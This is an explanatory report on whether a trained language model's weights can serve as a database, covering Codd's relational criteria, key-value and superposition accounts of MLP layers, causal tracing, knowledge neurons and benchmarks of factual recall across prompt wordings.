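# Can a trained neural network be used as a database? Retrieving, editing and auditing what its weights hold

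## What would a trained network have to do to count as a database?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. When asked for the capital of France, it answers correctly without consulting a document, search engine or table, so the basis for its answer must lie in its weights, the numbers set during training. Since 2019 researchers have compared such networks with databases, programs that store records and return them on request. How good the comparison is depends on what a database has to do and what a network does when asked a question.

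### From a prompt to a prediction

The network reads text as tokens: whole words, or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary. In most vocabularies the prompt "The capital of France is" makes five of them. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how likely each one is to come next. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the documentation of *LARQL*, a tool for querying a model's weights, shows "Paris" at 97.91%, "the" at 0.42% and "a" at 0.31%. That leaves about 1.4% for the other quarter of a million or so tokens. Longer text comes out one token at a time, as the software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

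$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_t p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The network computes probabilities from a prompt using its weights, or parameters, of which Gemma 3 4B has about four billion. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network computes probabilities for the next token in some real text. An algorithm compares these with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. This process repeats across an enormous body of text. Nobody enters a fact at any point. If the text often mentions that Paris is the capital of France, good prediction requires weights that favour "Paris" in that context, and the same weights must also work for every other sentence.

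Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with their answers. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. A user's prompt affects the answer but not the weights, which is why the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes memory in the weights from memory in the prompt and memory in external stores. This report compares the weights with a database.

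Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design (Gemma 3 4B has 34). The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer makes two additions to the stream $r$ at a position:

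$$r \leftarrow r + \text{attention}(r,\ \text{streams at earlier positions}), \qquad r \leftarrow r + \text{MLP}(r)$$

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The vector at "is" starts with no information about France. The attention part of a layer computes, from the vectors themselves, how much to draw from each earlier position, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions.

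The MLP layer (or feed-forward layer) handles one position at a time. In its plain form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, about ten thousand in each layer of Gemma 3 4B. A simple nonlinear function then pushes many of those numbers close to zero, and a second matrix turns the result into a vector, which the layer adds to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream at "is" into a score for every token, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities.

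A database looks up a record by finding the stored entry that matches the query and returning it, or reporting that there is none. Nothing in the network's computation looks like that search. A prompt about a country that never existed passes through the same matrices as the one about France and also produces a full list of probabilities. The architecture alone doesn't settle whether a trained network behaves as if it looked up records, or has learned some mechanism that amounts to doing so.

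### Triples, tables and six tests

Researchers usually compare networks with databases using the fact triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A database can store a triple as a row, and an experimenter can turn it into a prompt by leaving out the object. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, counted a model as knowing the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it could fill the blank in "Dante was born in ____". That definition covers only retrieval, and databases do much more than that.

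Much of the promise goes back to E. F. Codd's 1970 paper *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, which proposed that users should see data as relations. A relation is a set of rows, each with one value from each of several sets. A primary key, which is a column or combination of columns, uniquely identifies each row. In a table of capitals, the country is the key, so France has only one row. Codd mainly worried that programs depended on how the machine arranged its files. A program written to look for projects under parts would break when someone reorganised the file to put parts under projects. He wanted people to be able to ask for data without knowing how it was arranged.

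Codd's paper does not cover missing values or the source of each record. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) is a better guide to those. It compares GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, with knowledge bases, which are databases of facts about the world, such as Wikidata. Together, the two papers yield six tests.

1. The same answer however the question is put. Codd wanted users to be able to treat any columns as known and the rest as unknown, so the row that gives Paris for France also gives France for Paris. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, describe the property as a single source of truth: an open question and a multiple-choice question about the same capital should draw on one record.

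2. An explicit "no entry". A query for a country that the table lacks returns an empty result. Wikidata can go further and record that no value exists, as it does under "spouse" for Alan Turing, who never married. When Razniewski and colleagues gave GPT-3 the words "Alan Turing married", its top continuation was "Sara Lavington", at 21%.

3. An update that changes one record and everything derived from it. Suppose one table holds (Eiffel Tower, country, France) and another holds (France, capital, Paris). Neither contains the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands; the database works that out by joining the two tables on "France". Change the capital and the joined answer changes too, while Spain's row stays put. If the designers have kept the same information in two places, Codd's remedy was to declare the duplication as a constraint, so that the system can detect a state that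 violates it.

4. Real deletion. Once the row is gone, no query brings it back, whatever its wording. A system that merely declines to show the row has hidden it. (Backups are another matter, but an administrator knows where those are.)

5. A complete listing. In 2021 there were 73 winners of the Turing Award, and Wikidata held all of them. GPT-3's ranked continuations of "the Turing Award was won by" mixed winners with other people, and Razniewski and colleagues could find no rule for how far down the ranking to go.

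6. A known source for each entry. Codd mentions only a journal of transactions, useful for tracking down the input that caused an inconsistency, but modern knowledge bases commonly attach references to their statements. GPT-3 placed Turing's death in Warrington; he died in Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues suspected that reports of a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent, London, near his birthplace, had caused the error. They had no way to confirm it.

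None of the six tests depends on whether the entries are true, so a very accurate model could fail most of them even though a database full of errors can pass them all. Even a real database needs help to pass every test. Codd expected that a system would usually lack the semantic information to deduce which of its tables constrain one another, so somebody has to declare those constraints.

Other authors list different requirements. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) summarises those in a 2022 review by AlKhamissi and colleagues as access to knowledge, editing, consistency across equivalent wordings, reasoning over what the model stores, and explainability. Codd did not require reasoning of his systems, which he described as noninferential. But a model could meet all five requirements without ever reporting that an entry is missing or producing a full list.

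### Where the comparison came from

Petroni and colleagues had a practical reason for testing language models as knowledge bases. Building a knowledge base from text normally takes software that finds names, works out which names refer to the same thing and extracts the relations between them, and errors in one step spread to the next. A language model learns directly from raw text, needs no schema (the fixed list of relations that a database allows) and can be asked about anything. On their benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences, BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights, did about as well as a knowledge base that conventional software had extracted from text. But their title ends in a question mark, and they warned that BERT might only have learned which subjects and objects tend to occur together.

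Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. They took T5, a model pretrained largely to restore missing stretches of text, and finetuned it to answer questions without seeing the articles that contained the answers, a setting they likened to a closed-book exam. On the test set of TriviaQA, a quiz-question collection, the exact-match score rose from 29.1% for the version with 220 million weights to 50.1% for the version with 11 billion. Extra pretraining on sentences with missing names and dates raised the large version's score to 60.5%, higher than the scores of many systems of the time that could search an external text collection.

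The paper helped start the comparison between trained networks and databases, and its conclusion also lists most of the database features its model lacked. The model gave no indication of what information an answer drew on, and it produced realistic-looking but invented answers when it was unsure. Training did not guarantee that the model would learn any particular fact, and it provided no explicit way to update or remove one.

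Heinzerling and Inui took up the idea at larger scale in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), asking whether a model could store every triple in a knowledge base the size of Wikidata. Critics re-examined the early successes, and *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) collects their complaints that some correct answers were easy to guess from the subject's name and that models gave inconsistent answers when researchers paraphrased or negated the prompt. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) adds that a model always "guesses", even when it never learned the fact. Razniewski and colleagues proposed a more modest use for language models, as a second opinion on facts that curators are considering adding to a knowledge base.

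In an April 2026 video, *LLMs Are Databases*, Chris Hay, the developer of LARQL, argued that a language model physically is a graph database, which stores facts as links between entities, and that the MLP layers are the graph. LARQL's slogan is "The model IS the database".

Three months later, *Confining Nondeterminism* (2026), a proposal for managing AI-driven research with database methods, also described the weights in database terms but reached a different conclusion. It classes them as a materialized view, a saved result that a system has computed from underlying data, which here is everything the model trained on. It describes this view as lossy and frozen between trainings, with no address for a single fact, no delete operation and no lineage. LARQL has a DELETE command, so the two descriptions can't both be entirely right.

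### Retrieval, storage and management

Hay's slogan combines three claims, and part of the disagreement comes from not separating them. The retrieval claim is that people can get facts out of a model by asking. Petroni and Roberts tested this claim, and "Paris" at 97.91% is an example of it. The storage claim is that the model keeps its facts as separable records, so that some identifiable part of the weights holds the capital of France and little else. The management claim is that people can change or delete individual facts, list them all, and trace each one to a source.

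A toy example shows how far they can come apart. Take three "facts": 1 goes with 2, 2 goes with 3, and 3 goes with 6. The curve

$$y = x^2 - 2x + 3$$

passes through all three points, so anyone who has its coefficients (1, −2, 3) can retrieve every fact perfectly. Yet no coefficient is the record of any one fact. Suppose the middle fact changes, so that 2 now goes with 4. The curve of this kind that fits is $y = 2x$, with coefficients (0, 2, 0). All three numbers have changed, although two of the three facts have not. The curve also returns a value where it has no fact at all: at $x = 4$ it gives 11 before the edit and 8 after it.

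This curve retrieves perfectly but lacks separable storage. Management only partly works, because an exact edit is possible but also changes the curve where nobody stored anything. A transformer has vastly more parameters, so it has room to keep facts apart, but whether training makes it do so is an empirical question. *Memory in Large Language Models* points to research that interprets the MLP layers as a key-value memory, which gives some support to the claim of separable storage. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) takes the opposite view, that facts are entangled with other learned representations, so removing one can disturb unrelated knowledge.

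Even clear evidence that a network stores facts separably would not settle whether those facts can be managed as they are in a database. An engineer might find and change only the weights that produce "Paris" after "The capital of France is", while the answer to "Which country has Paris as its capital?" depends on different weights. Without a catalogue of the stored facts, the engineer also could not tell which ones remain to be found.

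Researchers can't settle the storage claim from questions and answers alone, either. A network could give the same capital in every question format because it retrieves it from one record, or because it learned the fact separately for each format. Elhelo and colleagues make a similar point about training. Facts that become available in several formats at once may do so for reasons other than a shared store, but a fact that appears in one format and not in another is direct evidence against one. To find out where a fact is stored, researchers have to intervene on the network's internal parts.

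## Where in the network are facts held, and how are they recalled?

The MLP layers are the obvious place to look first, because they contain about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that an MLP layer does almost the same arithmetic as a key-value memory, a component that engineers had already built into some neural networks.

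### The MLP layer as a memory

Write $x$ for the vector that enters the layer, $k_i$ for the $i$-th row of its first matrix and $v_i$ for the $i$-th row of its second. Then

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The dot product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the key $k_i$. The layer adds up the values $v_i$, each weighted by $f(x\cdot k_i)$, where $f$ is a nonlinear function. Each weight is the activation of one neuron, so a layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096 keys and 4,096 values. Every key that matches to some degree adds its value to the output, whereas a primary key in a database picks out a single row.

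Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, ten per layer, they searched the training text for the 25 sentence openings that activated the key most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every key and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more keys responded to subject matter, such as one in the last layer that responded to passages about television shows.

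The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the network's output matrix ranks tokens by how strongly the value would promote them if it acted alone. If keys and values paired a context with its continuation, the top token should often match the word that came next in the key's strongest example. It almost never did in the lower ten layers, and the match rate rose only to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most of the pairs don't look like stored answers.

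The memories also acted together, with a typical input activating between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, none of the layer's values ranked the layer's top token first. When a value agreed with the layer, the token was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of". Also, a pattern like "ends in 'substitutes'" isn't a fact. The experiment supports the key-value description of how the layer computes, but it did not test whether one key and one value hold one fact triple.

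*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these raw memories with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations in units that people find easier to interpret. It finds the raw memories nearly as interpretable, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect an MLP layer directly. However, a unit can have a clear meaning, such as "military bases", without being a database record.

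### Overlapping keys and superposition

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, read the same layer differently. They treated the whole list of neuron activations as a single key, so a fact doesn't need a neuron of its own. On this reading the second matrix is a linear associative memory, a design that Kohonen and Anderson each described in 1972. Its simplest version stores key-value pairs by adding them together in one matrix:

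$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top},\qquad Wk=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot k)$$

A query $k$ brings back every stored value at once, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query. Take two pairs, with keys $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and values $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$. The matrix is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wk_1=(1,\,0.6)$$

The result is the right answer at full strength plus 0.6 times the other answer, because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6. If $k_2$ were $(0,1)$, at right angles to $k_1$, the result would be exactly $(1,0)$.

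A better choice of weights can remove the leak. Meng and colleagues take the matrix that minimises the squared error over all the pairs, which here is

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix returns exactly $(1,0)$ for $k_1$ and $(0,1)$ for $k_2$. The −0.75 belongs to neither fact alone, because it cancels the overlap between their keys. These two pairs also determine every entry of the matrix. Given $(0,1)$, a key that nobody stored, it returns $(-0.75,\,1.25)$, and changing that output would cause an error on at least one of the first two pairs.

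In two dimensions, only two keys can be at right angles to each other. A space of $d$ dimensions has exactly $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use the nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "is about basketball") than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The drawback is the leak seen in the toy case, which they call interference.

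A nonlinear function can filter out much of this interference. Subtracting 0.6 from each number in $(1,\,0.6)$ and setting any negative result to zero gives $(0.4,\,0)$, which is weaker but has no trace of the other value. This works as long as few features are active at once, because small amounts of interference from many features can add up to more than the filter removes.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training small networks to compress 20 features into five numbers and reconstruct them. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. So did a network with a nonlinear output when all the features were active all the time. When the features were mostly inactive, the nonlinear network kept more than five, at first by arranging some of them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. These were tiny networks trained on artificial data, and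 Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much carries over to real ones.

Facts do seem well suited to superposition, though. A model processing a sentence about a basketball player rarely has to recall Augustus's birthplace at the same token, so facts about the two can share weights with little harm. If language models store facts this way, their weights hold them much as the coefficients of the earlier toy curve held its three facts.

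### How many facts fit?

Storage is limited even with superposition. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nichani and colleagues that a one-layer transformer can store a number of facts proportional to its number of parameters. The proof also shows that attention and MLP weights can substitute for each other as storage, so in principle facts don't have to be stored in the MLP layers.

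Two experiments have estimated that proportion in bits. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so picking one city out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate, and found that the models learned about 2 bits per parameter, provided each fact appeared on the order of a thousand times in training. Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings and got about 3.6 bits per parameter.

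The higher figure measures how much raw data the weights can store, since random strings have no regularities to learn. The lower figure counts only the information in facts about people, and a model that learns biographies also has to learn the sentences they come in. For a model with four billion parameters, like Gemma 3 4B, the lower rate comes to about 1 gigabyte and the higher to about 1.8 gigabytes. Neither figure measures how many facts an ordinary model has stored, because most facts in ordinary training text appear far fewer than a thousand times.

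He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Large-Scale Knowledge Base*, trained two sizes each of T5 and Meta's open LLaMA-2 models on 46 million real facts from Wikidata. They wrote each fact as a triple in the form "Subject: … Relation: … Object:". On a sample of 426,000 triples, the smaller T5 learned to reproduce over 95% of the objects exactly. On the full set, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did little better than the 7-billion-parameter one, and He and colleagues concluded that the smaller model already had enough capacity.

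A rough calculation supports them. The triples involve 10.5 million entities, so naming an object takes at most about 23 bits, and all 46 million objects take about 1.1 billion bits, not counting the spelling of the names. At 2 bits per parameter, 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Yet triples with rare entities or relations remained harder to memorise at every model size, so storage capacity was probably not what limited these models.

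### Tracing one fact through the layers

None of this says which weights produce "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". Meng and colleagues approached that question with causal tracing, a method that damages the computation and then repairs it one piece at a time. It needs three runs of the network on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every intermediate vector.
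2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the network carry on from there.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it wins back:

$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

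They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the final token of the prompt in the last layers helped a great deal, as expected, because the network computes its prediction from there. More surprisingly, restoring a single vector much earlier, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points.

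Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately to see which mattered at the early site. Restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. In a further test, they restored a vector at the subject's last token but kept the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so the clean information evidently has to pass through the middle MLP layers.

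"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream. Under this proposal, attention in higher layers then copies what the prediction needs. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well, which would mean that facts have no fixed location within those layers.

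Causal tracing locates the vectors that carry information about the answer during one prediction. It doesn't directly identify the weights that store the answer, and it has proved a poor guide to which weights to edit. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the traces in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* and found that the separation into an early and a late site was missing for many facts.

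### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give a more detailed account of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied about 1,200 facts in each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the open 6-billion-weight GPT-J, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their main method was to block attention between chosen positions over several consecutive layers and measure how far the probability of the answer fell. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct answer is "Apple", they describe three stages of recall.

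In the early layers, the vector at the last token of the subject's name gathers information about the subject. Geva and colleagues, who call this enrichment, measured it by converting the vector into a ranking of tokens and calculating what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's raw token vectors, and rose to nearly 50% in the higher layers. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

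Information about the relation ("is owned by") also moves to the final position of the prompt. Blocking attention from the final position to the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. The effect was largest in earlier layers than those where the subject mattered most.

In the third stage, attention at the final position extracts the attribute from the enriched subject vector. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer added an update to the residual stream with the final answer as its top token for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Attention also did more than pass along a finished answer, because just before extraction the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject vector favoured.

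Attention layers may store some facts themselves, as well as retrieve those stored in the MLP layers. An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel with separate weights. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject's tokens to the attribute. About 150 heads in GPT-2 held such links, and some held hundreds. Part of what the model has stored about Beats Music may therefore lie outside the MLP layers.

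Some heads contribute to the answer without any information about the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes relation heads, which attend to the words for the relation and raise the probability of many answers of the right type. With a prompt about a capital, a head like that would favour capital cities in general. This explains why wrong answers of the right kind so often appear just below the correct one. The final answer is the token with the highest total after many such additions, and a database query has no counterpart to a component that votes for every value in the column. (Preliminary results in the same work suggest that the relation heads of larger models depend more on the subject.)

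The order of the stages also depends on the architecture. In GPT-style models, each position receives information only from earlier ones, so if the subject comes first, the subject's vector has to gather facts before the network has processed the relation. Diffusion language models, by contrast, fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and their attention runs in both directions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) adapted causal tracing to one such model, LLaDA-8B, and found that its first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's position.

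The next eight MLP layers use the mixture to look up the fact. Restoring those MLP layers alone recovered 78% of the lost effect, and restoring the first attention layer with them recovered 94%. No single MLP layer accounted for more than about 3%. The key in such a model depends on the question's wording as well as its subject, so two phrasings of the same question can produce different keys.

### Relations as linear maps

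If an enriched vector for Miles Davis already contains his instrument, his birthplace and much else, some operation has to pick out the instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one simple formula could do it for every musician. Let $s$ be the vector at the end of the subject's name, partway through the network, and $o$ the vector from which the network finally predicts. Between them lie many layers of nonlinear computation. Hernandez and colleagues replaced all of those layers with

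$$o\approx\beta W_r s+b_r$$

where the matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ depend on the relation but not on the subject. They didn't train these. They took eight example subjects, calculated how a small change in $s$ would change $o$ for each, and averaged the results. The constant $\beta$ corrects for the fact that this procedure underestimates the size of the change.

They measured how often the formula's top token matched the model's own, using only facts that GPT-J got right. For 48% of the 47 relations, which covered facts, common sense, word forms and gender stereotypes, a formula reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear formula they tried matched more than 6% of those answers.

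They also ran the formula backwards to calculate what to add to the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Such changes tended to succeed more often for relations where the formula was more accurate (a correlation of 0.84), so the model probably uses the linear pattern.

Where the formula works, a relation behaves rather like a column in a table, and one operation returns the instrument for any musician. The model still answers correctly when the formula fails, but it does so in some other way. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the failures often involved names of people or companies, and suggested that a linear code at one layer might not be able to represent so many possible answers.

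Rohweder and colleagues found the same unevenness in OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model, where the formula agreed with the model for 87.5% of capitals and 7.5% of people's fathers. They think the difference comes mainly from the subject's vector. For each subject, they estimated what the model was likely to produce after the neutral words "is known for", without using any information about the relation. Capitals often ranked high in these estimates for countries, while fathers seldom did for people. The higher the model's eventual answer ranked, the better the linear formula worked, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

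High scores can be misleading because these tests check only the first token of the answer. For the universities that people attended, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a formula that always returned that word would look quite accurate. High scores for gender can also be misleading, because there are only two possible answers.

### Is there a neuron for Dublin?

The boldest version of the storage claim gives each fact a handful of neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for them in the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. They scored every neuron by how much it contributed to the probability of the right answer. For a neuron with normal activation $\bar w$, the score is

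$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

To score a neuron, they turned it up gradually from zero to its normal level and added up the resulting changes in the probability of "Dublin". They then kept only the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, to exclude those that responded to the wording itself.

Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of its answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons picked only for being highly active had almost no effect. A fact's neurons also responded much more to web texts containing both its subject and its answer than to texts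 with only the subject.

The figure of four neurons per fact is weaker evidence than it seems that BERT stores each fact in only a few neurons. Dai and colleagues adjusted their selection threshold until the average fell between two and five, so the method would have produced a small number however widely BERT spread its facts. The 29% drop is more informative, and it suggests that facts are spread beyond these neurons, since an answer kept about 71% of its probability on average when all its "knowledge neurons" were silenced.

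Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar, looking for the neurons responsible for the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun. They found one for the singular and another for the plural, in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "two" and "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which is grammatical with singular and plural nouns but more common with plurals. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together more than a rule of grammar.

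Editing the neurons reversed no more than 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which the same kind of edit produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that calling these knowledge is a mistake.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A memory can hold both grammar and facts, so finding grammar in the same place doesn't show that the facts are missing. The experiments do undermine the inference that a few neurons hold a fact because they influence the answer. If hundreds of other neurons also contribute, as they did in the Wikipedia model of 2020, we would expect those few to have only weak effects.

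In 2023 researchers tried to work out the whole mechanism by which a model recalls one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They first found that early attention layers combine the pieces of a name such as "Michael Jordan" at its last token, and five MLP layers then turn the combined name into a vector from which the sport can be read off with a linear formula. When the researchers ran these five layers alone, outside the model, they still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

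But they could not explain how the five layers did the lookup. It was not confined to particular neurons or to a single layer. Cutting the connections between the layers broke the result, so the layers were not simply repeating the same calculation. Small networks that memorised arbitrary labels for pairs of integers were just as hard to explain, even though the researchers had made up all the data themselves.

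The early layers may contain no further structure that people can interpret. Nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so the network has no rule to learn, and its intermediate steps need not mean anything to a person. The researchers advised treating these layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors they produce, without trying to interpret the steps inside.

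## How reliably does asking a question retrieve what is stored?

A model goes through several steps to get from a subject's name to an answer, and any of them can fail. A wrong answer may therefore mean either that the weights don't hold the fact or that they hold it but the question didn't retrieve it.

### One template per relation

The first large benchmark could not separate these two cases. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* introduced LAMA (Language Model Analysis), whose largest part has about 34,000 Wikidata triples covering 41 relations. The researchers wrote one template for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in ____", and a model scored a point if it ranked the right word above about 21,000 others. They excluded answers longer than one token.

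BERT-large scored 32.3% on these triples, compared with 22% for always giving the most common answer for each relation. It scored 74.5% on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals, but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations.

Some of the errors were near misses. Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence, and BERT-large gave Florence almost the same probability as Rome but ranked Rome first. The correct word was among the top ten predictions for about 60% of the triples and among the top hundred for about 80%. A high rank is weaker evidence of storage than it looks, because some attention heads raise the probability of every answer of the right type, and Florence would rank high among Italian cities even if the model hadn't stored Conti's birthplace.

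Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores were a lower bound, because a different template sometimes worked better. They pointed out that a knowledge base has the same weakness, since a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing if the relation is named "works-for". But a knowledge base has a schema where the user can look up the right name, which a language model lacks.

### Rewording the question

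Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise the lower bound by finding better prompts. They took some prompts from the words that link known subjects and objects in Wikipedia sentences, and made others by translating existing prompts into German and back. Choosing the best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-large's score from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted mixture of prompts raised it to 43.9%.

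Small changes in a prompt's wording could matter a lot. BERT's first choice for "DirectX is developed by ____" was Intel, but for "____ released the DirectX" it was Microsoft, which is correct. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in one template about sports positions raised accuracy by 23.2 percentage points.

BERT-large scored 56.1% when a fact counted as retrieved if any prompt worked. Some of the extra successes must be luck, because the model gets dozens of guesses, one per prompt, and some relations have few common answers. For example, more than half of the answers for "native language" are French.

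Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested how often a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. They wrote and checked 328 phrasings for 38 relations, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ____" and "Seinfeld premiered on ____". They made the task easier by letting the model choose only among the objects that occur with each relation. BERT-large gave the same answer to both phrasings in 61.1% of pairs.

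The share of facts retrieved from BERT-large depended heavily on how success was defined. It was 48.1% with the original LAMA template, 65.7% if at least one phrasing had to succeed, and 29.5% if every phrasing had to succeed. Consistency alone is weak evidence of stored knowledge, since a program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time.

Rewording seems to matter less for recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared questions that kept close to Wikipedia's wording with conversational versions of the same questions. They found no significant difference in 104 comparisons across 13 models. But they compared overall success rates, so their tests would not detect a rewording that made a model miss some facts and retrieve an equal number of others.

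Unlike the result of a database query, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on how the wrong options are worded. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about 12% to 13% for models with one to eight billion weights. Frontier models were also sensitive to rewording.

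### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues use two definitions to distinguish facts a model can retrieve with one phrasing from facts it can retrieve with every phrasing. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking a subject to an object that appears later in the same passage. Two tasks measure encoding. Both show the model the passage up to the object. In one, the model continues the text, and in the other, it answers a question about what comes next.

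Four other questions measure knowledge without the passage. Two are direct questions, whose answer is the object, and two are reverse questions, whose answer is the subject. Each kind comes in two wordings. The model answers every question eight times, and another model grades the answers. Leaving out answers that the grader can't mark clearly right or wrong, the grade of a question $q$ is

$$g(q)=\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers}+\text{incorrect answers}}$$

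If $E_f$ is the set of two encoding tasks for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the set of four questions, then

$$f \text{ is encoded if } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for some } q\in E_f$$

$$f \text{ is known if } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for every } q\in Q_f$$

The researchers measured knowledge both with and without thinking, meaning text that a model generates to work towards an answer before giving it. They measured encoding only without thinking, to make it harder for a model to reason its way to the missing words.

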